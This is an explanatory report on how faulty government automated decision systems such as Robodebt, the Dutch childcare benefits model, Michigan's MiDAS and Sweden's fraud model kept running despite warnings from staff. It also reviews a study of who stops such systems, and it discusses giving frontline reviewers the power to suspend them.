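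Campbell's breaches included failing to respond sufficiently to whistleblowers' complaints, according to The New Daily. The taskforce also found that senior leaders had intimidated staff and that people in DHS often saw criticism as delaying government policy. In that setting, Taylor's question about whether a debt existed would have sounded like an obstacle to meeting the target.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) investigated six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it, and published its findings in March 2026. It found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a general manager at DHS, intentionally misled DSS officials in 2015 while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal. Wilson intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017, although she had raised concerns about averaging in January 2015. The NACC did not refer either for prosecution, because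 their key admissions cannot be used as evidence in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was insufficient.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission cleared the other four, including Campbell and the former prime minister Scott Morrison, who had been social services minister in 2015. Clearing Campbell is consistent with the findings against her under the code of conduct, because the commission had to decide whether specific acts were corrupt, not whether she had dealt properly with a warning from her staff.

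### What the recommendations would change

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) lists 57 recommendations. The government counts 56 and a closing observation. It accepted all 56, some only in principle, but rejected the observation, which called for the repeal of a law that keeps Cabinet documents secret. These are the recommendations most relevant to Taylor's case:

| Recommendation | What it asks for | Progress |
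|---|---|---|
| 13.1 | Genuine consultation with frontline staff on new programmes | Accepted in 2023, with a promise to seek their experience |
| 13.2 | Better ways for frontline staff to give feedback, and for managers to review and answer it | Accepted in 2023, with a reference to existing feedback channels |
| 15.1 | A statement in each new policy proposal on whether it needs a change in the law | In effect, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission |
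| 17.1 | A consistent legal framework for automated decisions | The government promised one in 2023 |
| 17.2 | A body to monitor and audit automated decisions | Accepted, at least in principle |
| 19.5 and 19.6 | A final version of draft legal advice within three months, or a written reason for leaving it as a draft | Accepted, at least in principle |
| 21.1 | A legal duty on officials to help the Ombudsman | In effect, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission |

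The National Anti-Corruption Commission reported in general terms that the government had carried out the recommendations on the budget process and on how agencies respond to the Ombudsman, so it made no recommendations of its own. Parliament also changed the law in August 2024 to make clear that the Public Service Commissioner can investigate former agency heads, which was part of recommendation 23.7.

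There is less sign of progress on automated decisions. In March 2026, the independent member of parliament Kate Chaney was still calling for stronger regulation of their use in government (*NACC’s report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families*).

None of the 57 recommendations gives staff the power to suspend a system. Recommendation 13.2 comes closest to dealing with Taylor's problem, but it requires only that managers have a process for reviewing and answering feedback. It does not require them to test a claim that the system is unlawful, set a deadline for an answer, or send an unresolved dispute to someone outside the department. DHS could have presented the meeting and assurance Taylor got as such a process.

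The body proposed in recommendation 17.2 could have helped more, because its auditors could have compared a sample of averaged debts with payslips without relying on DHS's account of the scheme. But the recommendation mentions only powers to monitor and audit, not a power to halt a system.

The rule on draft legal advice might have made the most difference. With a three-month limit, DSS would have had to finalise the Clayton Utz advice by November 2018 or record why it had not. A final version would have been much harder to ignore, and averaging might have ended a year earlier. The decision to stop would still have belonged to ministers and department heads, as it did in 2024, when a department head paused the unlawful cancellations under the Targeted Compliance Framework.

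## How did the Dutch childcare benefits and Michigan unemployment systems run on despite known errors?

In March 2017 a legal adviser at the Dutch tax authority told its benefits managers that they had stopped about 300 people's childcare benefit on the wrong legal ground. Like Colleen Taylor in the Robodebt case, she could reach senior managers but could not stop anything herself, and two years later the families still had no compensation. In Michigan, a computer system called MiDAS flagged more than 50,000 cases as unemployment fraud between 2013 and 2015. In many of them no official checked the accusation first, so nobody was doing the job in which the errors were easiest to see.

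### The Dutch hunt for benefit fraud

Toeslagen, the benefits office of the Dutch tax authority, pays parents childcare benefit in advance each month and settles the final amount after the year ends. In 2013, after a scandal known as the "Bulgarian fraud", a new law pushed the office to look harder for fraud. The tax authority also set up a team to investigate intermediaries, such as agencies that match parents with childminders. The team passed its findings to the benefits office, which then examined the parents.

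PwC's *Reconstructie en tijdlijn van het 'memo-Palmen'* (2021), which the finance ministry commissioned, describes two ways the office cut parents off. In a "soft stop", it ended payments while asking for proof of entitlement, before the deadline to send it. In a "hard stop", it cancelled the benefit retroactively and demanded the money back. The office gave up soft stops in 2016.

In one investigation of a childminding agency, code-named Hawaii, the office ended the benefit of 232 families who used the agency. The rules made small gaps in a family's records very expensive. Parents had to pay part of the childcare cost themselves, and until 2017 the Council of State, which hears final appeals in these cases, always held that parents who left any of their share unpaid lost the whole year's benefit. For example, if childcare cost €10,000 a year and the benefit covered €9,000, a family that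 paid only €900 of its own €1,000 share would owe the office €9,000.

### What the risk model did

The benefits office also used a model to choose which childcare and rent benefit claims its staff would check by hand. The Dutch finance ministry (Ministerie van Financiën, 2021) reports that the model ran every month from April 2013 to November 2019. It scored each claim's risk of error from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90% of claims scored below 0.2. Staff checked as many of the highest-scoring claims as they had time for. Meanwhile, new claimants waited for their money, sometimes for months, and existing claimants waited for any increase they had asked for.

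Staff, not the model, decided who was entitled to benefits, and they did so without knowing a claim's score or why the model had selected it. This meant they could not defer to the score, but it also kept them from noticing that a particular indicator was skewing the model's selections. Because they handled only the selected claims, they could not compare them with the rest. Parents could wrongly lose benefits if their documents went missing or the office recorded them badly.

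Staff had built the model from past claims that had proved correct or incorrect. One indicator was Dutch nationality, and lacking it raised a claimant's score. The deputy ombudsman questioned this in 2013. After the office explained the model, the deputy concluded that its rules were not discriminatory in design but could be in practice. The office dropped the indicator for childcare benefit in October 2018 and for rent benefit after April 2019. It did so because nationality had become a much weaker predictor of errors, not because anyone had upheld the objection.

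*Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, a later official analysis, counts about 92,000 manual checks on about 79,000 people between 2014 and 2019. In childcare benefit, the people the model selected were very different from claimants in general:

| | Selected for a check | All recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Had Dutch nationality | 79% | 96% |
| Had a partner | 23% | 86% |
| Average income of the claimant | €14,948 | €38,485 |

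Part of the difference is innocent, because people on low incomes receive the largest benefits and so may have to repay the most after an error. Still, the difference was large enough that anyone who compared the two groups would have seen it. The office had evaluated the model's technical performance and yield, but it did not properly examine which people the model selected until late 2019, when an outside advisory committee asked.

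In July 2020 the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, found that using nationality in the model was unlawful and discriminatory. It later fined the finance minister €2.75 million for this and other misuse of nationality data. The authority had opened its investigation after a tip in April 2017. In July 2017 the benefits office incorrectly told the authority that it held no information on second nationalities.

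### Palmen's memorandum

The legal adviser, Sandra Palmen, wrote about the treatment of the Hawaii families, not the model. In September 2016 she had become the office's first technical coordinator, responsible for professional and legal standards. Later that year a manager asked her to look into Hawaii, partly because the National Ombudsman had begun to investigate it. On 8 March 2017 the Council of State broke with its earlier all-or-nothing approach by upholding a ruling that gave one of the parents €7,112 in benefit for eight months of 2014.

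Palmen wrote her memorandum two days later. She still thought the case against the childminding agency was strong, but she found that the benefits office had undermined it by using the wrong legal ground, disregarding the parents' legal protection and leaving objections unanswered for two years. She called the office's conduct "laakbaar", or reprehensible.

She advised the managers to uphold the parents' complaint and offer a settlement in which the parents would receive compensation and give up further appeals. She also told them to reconsider and better coordinate the office's procedures, and asked how the office could have opened such an investigation without written instructions. She warned that the matter would reach the state secretary, the junior minister in charge, if they did not adopt the Ombudsman's recommendations.

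The managers took the memorandum seriously at first. PwC quotes one who was shocked by the effects of "our uncoordinated actions" and expected an exceptionally big issue. The same manager had a sentence softened in which Palmen regretted that nobody had consulted her about the appeal to the Council of State and said she would have advised against it. The director agreed to discuss the memorandum at the management team's away day on 14 March.

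The team set up a working group to negotiate with a lawyer who represented some of the families. The group rejected Palmen's settlement because parents would lose their right of appeal. One manager also argued that parents could get more by proving their full entitlement. That was reasonable in principle, but it meant sending parents back to an office that had let their documents pile up and had argued over what counted as proof. The lawyer questioned the demand for documents and wanted a single settlement for all the clients. The talks broke down in June 2017, and a second attempt failed in September.

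The managers told PwC they had acted on the memorandum, because the working group dealt with compensation and the team had started revising its procedures. The chair of a later debate in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, said the office had not followed the advice. Both statements are defensible, but the families got no compensation from the talks. The director did not show the memorandum to the head of the tax authority, preferring to wait for the Ombudsman's findings.

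Palmen left in May 2017, partly because the managers had decided not to place her post directly under a member of their team. Her position had been high enough for senior management to hear her advice, but the people whose conduct she had criticised decided whether to follow it.

If they had accepted it, the Hawaii families might have received compensation years earlier, but the risk model would have kept running. The model was only loosely connected to the Hawaii investigation. Its scores also went to a screening team that helped start fraud investigations, but the Hawaii investigation began with reports from municipal health inspectors.

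### How the memorandum came to light

Palmen's memorandum had no date, addressee or signature, and nobody sent it to the management team's secretary for filing. In 2018 internal auditors searched the tax authority's shared drive for documents on Hawaii by file and folder name rather than by content, and did not find the memorandum.

The memorandum resurfaced on 4 June 2019, when an internal review concluded that the original Hawaii investigation had been too weak to justify what the office did to the parents. The state secretary, Menno Snel, asked whether anyone had raised doubts before. A colleague asked Palmen, who sent the memorandum the same day. Officials mentioned it in a draft fact sheet, then replaced that fact sheet three days later with one on another subject. An official also asked a colleague not to save the memorandum in the ministry's document system, and later said this was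 to avoid confusing the search for who had received it.

Two more inquiries then left out the warning. In March 2020, government auditors learned of it two days before they published their report, and omitted it because it did not add to the answer to their research question. That August, Palmen sent it in for a parliamentary committee. The official collecting the documents did not forward it, because managers had never passed it up to the deputy head of the tax authority or anyone more senior.

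Members of parliament found the reference to the memorandum in the archived draft fact sheet and asked for it in October 2020. The ministry released a redacted version that month and the full text in December.

The committee published its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), on 17 December 2020. According to Ministerie van Financiën (2020), it found violations of the basic principles of the rule of law and blamed the legislature and the courts as well as the tax authority. The criticism of the courts is relevant to how the office treated warnings, because before March 2017 managers could answer a complaint about the all-or-nothing rule by pointing to the Council of State. That answer stopped working just as Palmen wrote the warning.

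A second parliamentary inquiry published its report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"), in February 2024. In a debate a year later, recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Rapport parlementaire enquêtecommissie Fraudebeleid en Dienstverlening*, the opposition member Stultiens said the report's main message was that another benefits scandal could happen tomorrow. Stultiens counted Palmen's memorandum among the many warnings that nobody had taken seriously enough.

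### Who switched off the model and the blacklist

The benefits office stopped running the risk model in November 2019 because it needed the staff who checked the selected claims to work through a backlog of objections and complaints. It had not yet decided that anything was wrong with the model, so the last set of scores stayed in use until mid-July 2020. Officials used them to help choose addresses for joint inspections and to decide whether to look into people whom a separate body had named in connection with terrorist financing.

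The management team ended the model for good in July 2020 because it did not comply with EU data protection law. The same team, though not necessarily the same people, had received Palmen's memorandum. The office had not adequately described the privacy risks in a formal assessment, which it adopted only in March 2021, eight months after abandoning the model. If any adviser had been asked to examine the model, a warning could have reached someone with the power to suspend it.

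The tax authority also kept a blacklist, the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV), in which staff recorded signs of possible fraud. It grew out of spreadsheets that a local office had started around 2001. By early 2020 it held 244,273 people, according to Vijlbrief and Van Huffelen (2020), the two state secretaries then responsible. *Tijdlijn Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV)*, the official timeline, shows how it was switched off twice:

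| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 21 January 2019 | The directorate that used the blacklist most received a draft assessment of its privacy risks |
| 24 May 2019 | The IT department switched the blacklist off to examine who could export data from it |
| 27 May 2019 | The director who owned it had it restored, with fewer users and tighter export rights |
| 26 November 2019 | Managers adopted an updated assessment and decided to replace the blacklist |
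| 10 February 2020 | Journalists asked the ministry about it |
| 20 February 2020 | The head of information security read the assessment and advised the owner that evening to stop |
| 26 February 2020 | The data protection officer received a request for urgent advice and recommended stopping the same day |
| 27 February 2020 | The owner ordered the shutdown |

The first suspension lasted from a Friday to a Monday. It dealt with the risk of a data leak, and the blacklist went back into use without anyone settling whether keeping it was lawful. In November the managers knew enough to want a replacement but left the old system in use.

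The two officials who recommended the shutdown each did so less than a day after being asked or reading the assessment. A draft of the assessment had existed for 13 months by then. It reached the head of information security through the press office, which was handling the journalists' questions. The tax authority had no routine for showing such problems to the staff who could recognise them.

The data protection authority later fined the tax authority a then-record €3.7 million over the blacklist, according to Computable's *AP legt fiscus recordboete op voor zwarte lijst* (2022). The penalty reflected the number of people affected and how long the violations had lasted.

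### How MiDAS accused people of fraud

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, to decide who qualified for unemployment benefits and who had obtained them by fraud. From late 2013 to mid-2015, the system flagged 53,633 cases as fraud, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). In many of these cases, the agency acted on the software's finding without an official deciding whether the person had done anything wrong.

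Michigan charged a penalty of four times the disputed amount, the highest rate in the country, so a supposed overpayment of $5,000 led to a $20,000 penalty. Government Technology reported that the state's unemployment agency also took money from people's wages and seized their tax refunds.

Michigan officials refused to explain what had gone wrong. They would neither confirm nor deny one suspected cause, the transfer of data from the agency's 30-year-old mainframe. Records show that they should have known about the data problem more than a year before they stopped the automated findings in August 2015. At its average pace, the system would have flagged roughly 30,000 cases in a year.

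Employees may have raised concerns during that time. But where the software made the finding, no employee was responsible for checking it against the person's file before the agency sent it out. This differs from Robodebt, where compliance officers could see the wrong debts.

The people accused could also have exposed the fault, but the agency made that difficult. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reports that in April 2016 the state's auditor general said the agency needed to explain better why it was accusing them. People who do not know the basis for an accusation cannot easily show that the data behind it are wrong.

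### How many findings were wrong?

The state reviewed some of the 53,633 cases MiDAS had flagged and found that the system had been wrong in 93% of those it reviewed. Government Technology put the number of people falsely accused at 20,000 or more. At a 93% error rate, that would correspond to a review of about 21,500 cases.

Sander Levin, a Michigan congressman, responded to the 93% figure by calling for a review of every automated finding from the period. He said that running the system without people had broken federal law. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) describes a review of about 28,000 cases decided between 2013 and 2015. By May 2017, the agency had confirmed 52.5% of the cases it had examined that year and reversed 47.5%.

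Almost half of the findings checked in the second review were wrong. If that rate held for all 28,000, and none of them were in the first group, about 13,300 of them were wrong. Adding the first 20,000 gives more than 33,000 wrong findings, or about six in ten of all the cases MiDAS flagged. The lower rate in the second review may mean that staff had played some part in more of those cases.

### How the automated findings ended

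The agency itself stopped issuing fraud findings without human involvement in August 2015. It kept using MiDAS but required a person to verify each finding. This was a partial suspension, with staff as the fallback. FOX 17 reported that the agency promised in autumn 2015 to have employees start double-checking the results, so the checks may not have begun until after August.

The agency used the rest of the system for much longer, and in April 2024 it was still preparing to replace it with one from the consultancy Deloitte, according to WEMU (2024). The partial suspension therefore let the agency stop leaving fraud accusations to the software and keep processing claims for years.

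### What a reviewer could have seen

In Michigan, errors were so common that a single reviewer could have found the problem, without the sequential test described earlier or pooled results from 20 reviewers. If 93% of automated findings were wrong, a reviewer who checked ten against the files would expect to reject about nine. The agency could have had one employee check a few dozen findings in the first month, at almost no cost compared with reopening tens of thousands of cases later.

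Caseworkers already reviewed the claims that the Dutch model selected, and adding more reviewers would probably not have exposed its bias. Caseworkers who received many claims from low-income single parents could not easily tell that such parents made up a much smaller share of all claimants than of the claims they reviewed. The office's data specialists could have found this in any month after 2013 by comparing the selected claims with those of all claimants.

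In the Hawaii case, Palmen had read the file, knew the law and had put her conclusions in writing to the managers who could act on them, so the case did not need statistics or more reviewers. But she had no power to halt the office's demands on the families while someone outside the management team considered whether she was right.

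## Who has stopped automated decision systems in practice, and how often?

Robodebt, the Dutch risk model and MiDAS are well known because they ran for so long, so they cannot show how often people stop faulty systems. Perez surveyed the laws on stopping automated decision systems and also tried to count how many had been stopped.

The count uses the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms involving AI systems. The May 2026 version held 1,480 incidents going back to 2003. Perez set aside 80 to develop the coding rules and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, code the other 1,400. Each read the same reports without seeing the other's answers. Perez fixed the questions before the coding began. Perez set the rules for settling disagreements before applying them to the full set, but after seeing how the models disagreed on a preview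 of 200 incidents.

The models first asked whether AI was central to the harm. That question removed 187 incidents and left 1,213. In 972 of those (80%), nothing stopped the system. The other 241 ended in one of five ways:

| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of stops |
|---|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing its product | 76 | 32% |
| An order from a government agency | 58 | 24% |
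| A court order | 41 | 17% |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 | 14% |
| A technical stop built into the system | 32 | 13% |

Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day in 2016 after it began posting racist messages. In 2019 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after its flight-control software contributed to two fatal crashes. In 2022 a Brazilian court halted facial recognition in the São Paulo metro. Of the 41 court orders, 28 were based on public law, such as constitutional or human rights claims.

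A stop is hard to distinguish from a late reaction. Under Perez's rules, withdrawing a system after the harm is complete does not count as a stop. The study records no stop for a Silicon Valley shopping mall that took its security robots off patrol within days of one hitting a small child, but it does record one for Uber, which suspended its self-driving tests in 2018 after one of its cars had killed a pedestrian.

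Perez also grouped the incidents by how independently the system acted. People stopped 18% of systems with little autonomy, 23% of those that assisted a human decision, and 32% of those that acted over several steps with limited supervision. Benefits models and medical alerts probably belong to the first two groups. Perez warns that the autonomy labels are among the least reliable in the study.

### Why most of the systems kept running

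The models also labeled each incident by whether someone could have stopped the system. They labeled none as impossible to stop in principle. In 340 of the 972 unstopped incidents (35%), a stop was available and nobody used it. No stop was available in the other 632 (65%). In 506 of these, the technical means existed but nobody had the legal or institutional authority to use it, and in the remaining 126 the technology did not exist.

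Perez's example of missing authority is COMPAS, software that scores how likely US defendants are to reoffend. Journalists and defendants challenged its accuracy and its treatment of Black defendants, but neither the courts that heard the challenges nor anyone else halted it. An example of missing technology is a fatal 2016 crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a white lorry that its cameras could not distinguish from a bright sky.

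The balance between the two depends on the kind of harm:

| Kind of harm | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share lacking authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |

Timing probably explains much of the difference. A model that wrongly refuses benefits does its damage over weeks or months, and its owner can switch it off at any point in that time. Doing so requires no new technology, but someone must have the authority to order it. A collision takes a second or two, too little time for a manager or a court to act. Only a device that detects the hazard and reacts automatically would help, and in many of these incidents no such device existed.

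Speed does not explain every case. Chatbots account for 18 of the 51 physical harms where the technology was missing, mostly through self-harm or bad medical advice. In these cases, the missing technology was presumably a reliable way to recognise a dangerous conversation.

For an organisation that runs its own system, there is little difference between not using a stop and lacking the authority to stop. If an agency could switch off its model but had no legal duty to do so, one coder might record the stop as available because the agency could use it, while another might record it as absent because nobody could make the agency use it. The Australian department behind Robodebt was in this position for years. In many of the 506 incidents, the missing authority may therefore have been someone else's power to overrule the organisation, so the incidents do not show that the organisations themselves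 were powerless.

### How far to trust the figures

The 80% is the no-stop rate among cases in the database, not among all faulty systems. A hospital committee that pauses a bad alert after a week will rarely make the news, while a scheme that runs for four years probably will. Suppose organisations promptly stop half of 1,000 faulty systems, and the database includes 10% of those cases and 40% of the rest. It would then hold 50 stopped systems and 200 unstopped ones, a no-stop rate of 80%, although the true rate was 50%.

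Perez acknowledges this bias but calls it partial, because the database also accepts near harms, including those that someone interrupted. The database does not label these consistently, so nobody knows how many it contains.

A second problem is that only some of the incidents in the database involve software that decides many cases by the same rules. Most concern deepfakes, defamation, misinformation and biased classification, and half date from 2024 or later. A fake video that spreads across several websites is harder to stop than a benefits model that one agency controls, so the rate for benefits models could be quite different.

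The no-stop rate changes little under checks within the database. In about 80% of incidents, the two models agreed on what, if anything, had stopped the system. Among the 677 incidents that the models coded identically throughout, Perez found a no-stop rate of 82.6%. Settling the disputed incidents the other way would raise the rate for the full set to about 86%.

The findings on feasibility are weaker because the models gave the same answer in only about 60% of incidents. After allowing for chance, their agreement was 0.32, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. In 273 of the 972 unstopped incidents, their answers differed on whether a stop was available or absent. Where no other rule settled the matter, Perez counted the stop as available, which keeps the figure of 632 low.

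The models could also be wrong when they agreed. Perez reviewed 24 incidents on which they had agreed, chosen mostly from the harder and more serious ones, and changed the coding of five.

One coding rule also accounts for much of the gap between 506 and 126. It classifies harm from AI-generated content on platforms, such as deepfakes, as a lack of legal authority, on the ground that victims mainly need the law to require its removal. Claude cited this rule in 331 of the 506 incidents and Codex cited it in 322. Both cited it in 249, so at least one cited it in 404.

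Excluding those 404 incidents leaves 102 that lacked authority and 126 that lacked technology, which lowers the share lacking authority from 80% to 45%. Excluding only the 249 incidents in which both models cited the rule lowers the share to 67%. Perez tested a smaller change that affected only the 78 incidents the rule had settled after a disagreement, and the share fell to between 68% and 77%.

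None of these percentages fits benefits agencies, because Perez's breakdown does not separate out systems that decide cases. Deepfakes inflate the count of missing authority, and cars, robots and chatbots make up much of the count of missing technology. For systems that decide cases, the authority to stop them is probably missing more often than the technology, since their owners can nearly always switch them off, but the study does not measure this.

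### Can the study identify frontline staff?

Perez's five categories record who had the power to stop a system, not who noticed a problem. A private withdrawal might begin with an employee's complaint, a newspaper article or a falling share price. The coding scheme included a field for who triggered each stop, but Perez did not score it separately, and the technical supplement gives no results for it. The study therefore cannot show how many of the 241 stops began with frontline staff.

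Even a full set of results might not show internal warnings, because the models read at most eight public reports on each incident, and such reports seldom mention them. Colleen Taylor's emails about Robodebt became public through a Royal Commission, years after she wrote them. Perez's entry for Robodebt does not include Taylor, and it records a stop by court order, although the government stopped the system shortly before the court ruled.

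Individual cases show more clearly what staff did. In the four cases below, the power to stop the system belonged to a city politician, the agency that ran it, a court, and officials whom legislators could only petition.

### Amsterdam: a city ends its own pilot

Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation, a first selection normally made by a caseworker. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations and left out gender, nationality and age. An early version was still almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality. The city corrected this by reweighting the training data, then tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023.

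In the pilot, the model was supposed to reduce investigations but increased them, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted investigation. The bias also returned in the opposite direction. The newsroom Lighthouse Reports, which analysed the results with the city's help, found that the model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and also more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than other applicants.

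In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city politician in charge of social affairs, told the council, "I have decided to stop the pilot." He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with so much bias.

Enforcement officers checked whether each flagged application really needed investigating. Checks like these let the city count the wrong flags, which supplied evidence for stopping the system, but none of these officers is on record as asking for a halt. The project team was uneasy about more tests on real applicants because it could not be sure that the model did not discriminate, but its manager, Paul de Koning, wanted about 12 more months to improve the model.

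The city's Participation Council, an advisory committee that includes welfare recipients, whom the model would score, and their advocates, wrote in March 2022 that the experiment affected fundamental rights and that the city should end it. The city had already dropped some variables after hearing the council's concerns, but it went ahead with the pilot. Groot Wassink reached the same conclusion as the council 20 months after its letter.

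Several things made the decision easier than it was in Australia. The city had decided in advance to measure bias and accuracy. It had spent about €535,000, including a contract with Deloitte, and hoped to save €2.4 million a year, far less than the Australian government expected from Robodebt. The pilot had also ended, in September 2023 according to *Researchworthiness*, the official public entry on Smart Check in the Algorithm Register. Groot Wassink therefore only had to refuse to restart the system, rather than interrupt it while it was running.

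The city went back to its old process, in which caseworkers choose whom to investigate. Its analysis had found that caseworkers, too, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than other applicants. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, said that going back to this process was "a bit like no decision". Ending the pilot prevented the extra investigations, but the city still had to deal with its caseworkers' bias, and it has repeatedly postponed a promised report on the subject.

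### Sweden: an agency stops during an inquiry

The Swedish Social Insurance Agency used a machine-learning model to find possible fraud among parents who claimed benefit for staying at home with a sick child. Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model* dates the system to 2013. The agency's investigators checked the claims with the highest scores, which could delay parents' payments.

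In 2018 the agency's supervisory body, the ISF, reported that the model did not treat applicants equally. The agency rejected the finding and questioned the ISF's method. In 2020 the agency's data protection officer questioned whether the system was legal, according to Lighthouse Reports (2024). Amnesty International describes the officer's objection as a warning that the agency had no legal basis for profiling people. The model stayed in use for about five years after that objection.

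The evidence for the 2018 finding was strong. Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden's Suspicion Machine* analyses 6,129 people whom the agency investigated in 2017, of whom the model selected 5,082 and the agency picked 1,047 at random. The random group shows who makes mistakes when the model does not choose whom to investigate. Women in that group made no more mistakes than men, yet the model was more than one and a half times as likely to select a woman. Among people who had made no mistake, women were 1.7 times as likely as men to be investigated.

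The agency later designed its own fairness test, but it is unclear whether the test was ever used. A group failed the first step only if its share of the model's selections was double or half its share of the random sample, or differed from it by more than 30 percentage points. This rule could allow the model to select almost four times as many women as men. If a group failed both steps, a unit in the legal department could still approve the model. The 2017 model would have passed without that approval.

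Publicity led the agency to stop using the model after the internal warning had failed to do so. Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet published their findings in November 2024, after three years of refused requests for information. In June 2025 Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, opened an inquiry. Its opening letter, *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*, cites the Lighthouse article. On 5 September the agency replied that it had taken the model out of use a little over a month earlier. IMY's *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025) closed the case in November because the processing it had meant to examine had ended.

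The agency stopped using the model without being ordered to. It told Computer Weekly that it did so to assess whether the model complied with the EU AI Act, whose rules for high-risk systems did not yet apply. It also said it had no plans to bring the model back, because employers now sent it data on absences. That data let it check claims more directly.

Because the Swedish agency stopped using the model when it did, IMY never ruled on whether the model had been lawful. Another agency with a similar model therefore has no precedent to follow. The Swedish agency has said only that it has no plans to resume using the model.

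The data protection officer is the only employee known to have objected formally, and had no power to make the agency answer. Some employees spoke to the journalists in confidence. The fraud investigators saw the selected parents' files but, like the Dutch caseworkers, could not easily compare them with everyone else's. Anders Viseth, the official in charge of the model, cited the investigators' work in its defence, arguing that selection did not disadvantage anyone because a human investigator always made the final decision.

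### South Africa: a court rules, but the appeal continues

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month, about US$23, to people with almost no income. Since 2022, people have had to apply online, and software has checked their bank accounts and government databases for signs of other income. In many cases the regulations treated the software's answer as final, according to Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026). The article, by the legal scholar Mark Gaffley, says the number of recipients fell from 16 million at first to 5.6 million by 2022 because of the new process.

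One fault was that the software could treat any bank deposit as income, even a loan or money the applicant was holding for someone else. A caseworker could have caught the error in a minute by asking about the deposit. But no caseworker reviewed the result, according to Kamolane-Kgadima and Matizirofa (2026) in *Flawed Sassa grant algorithms deepen inequality and violate constitutional rights*.

Applicants could appeal, but only online. The claimants in the lawsuit put the database error rate at 33% and the share of appeals rejected at 99% (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*). If their figures are even roughly right, the appeals process corrected very few of the errors.

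There were no reviewers to report the pattern, so outside groups had to prove it in court. The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, began the case in July 2023, with the campaign group #PayTheGrants as co-applicant. In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria declared several of the regulations unconstitutional and invalid, including those that authorised the automated checks of bank accounts and databases.

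The High Court's judgment has not yet ended the vetting. Damons (2026) reports in *South Africa* that the government appealed, and that the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 and reserved judgment. The Treasury warned that expanding the grant as the High Court ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year. In September, 20 months after the High Court ruled against the system, Kamolane-Kgadima and Matizirofa still described it as wrongly excluding people.

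A court is a slow way to stop such a system, partly because of the sum at stake. The case covers who should qualify for the grant as well as how the software checks them, so the government could lose far more than the use of the software. If a caseworker could have suspended only the rule about bank deposits, the question would have been much narrower.

### The SMART tool: legislators who could only ask

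In September 2026 the FAA introduced an AI tool called SMART around the three main airports serving Washington and Baltimore. It combines 200 streams of data to help aviation specialists reduce delays and cancellations. It advises people rather than deciding cases, and the transport secretary, Sean Duffy, said a human would always manage the airspace.

Wilkinson (2026), in *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace*, describes how members of Congress tried to stop the FAA's AI tool. Don Beyer of Virginia called for its immediate suspension on the day it launched. In early October more than two dozen House Democrats asked Duffy and the head of the FAA to pause it until the two officials had answered questions about testing and oversight. On 13 October most of the Democrats on the House transport committee asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal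 agencies for Congress, to investigate.

None of these requests obliged the FAA to act, because the legislators could not order a pause by letter and the auditors can examine the tool and recommend changes but cannot switch it off. The tool was apparently still in use when Wilkinson reported on the letters on 14 October. By then Beyer had spoken to the head of the FAA, which eased some of his concerns, but he still signed the request for a pause.

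The legislators were concerned that the tool might invent safety information or interfere with controllers' judgment, and that the FAA had not shown otherwise. They did not cite a known error. They wrote that, according to several sources, frontline safety workers had learned of the launch only days beforehand or not at all. Staff given little or no notice would struggle to report a fault because they have had no time to learn how the tool normally behaves.

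## What must be in place for a reviewer's concern to lead to a suspension?

Most of the frontline staff in these cases could not suspend the system they worked with. An organisation can give them that power, let them require someone else to decide, or leave the decision to managers or an outside body. It also needs a way to report concerns, protection for the people who report them, and another way to make decisions while the system is suspended.

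### Who should have the power?

| Who may suspend | Likely error | Kind of system it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Any reviewer | Stopping a sound system too often | One with a cheap fallback, where a wrong output does serious harm at once |
| A named person, whom any reviewer can oblige to decide by a deadline | Stopping slightly late, or dismissing a sound concern in a hurry | Most systems for benefits, tax or hiring |
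| Only management or an outside body | Stopping too late | One that is dangerous to stop, or whose benefits a single reviewer cannot see, such as a sepsis alert |

In the benefits agency example, 20 reviewers each check 50 decisions a week, and a fault raises the error rate from 2% to 6%. If each reviewer suspended the system after finding three errors in a week, someone would stop a working system in about 80% of weeks. If they waited for five errors, this would happen in only about 6% of weeks, or three times a year. They would still stop a faulty system within a week 98% of the time, but only 29% of the time if they missed half the errors. Letting any reviewer suspend the system can therefore work, but only with an agreed threshold, because otherwise the most anxious reviewer decides when it stops for the whole agency.

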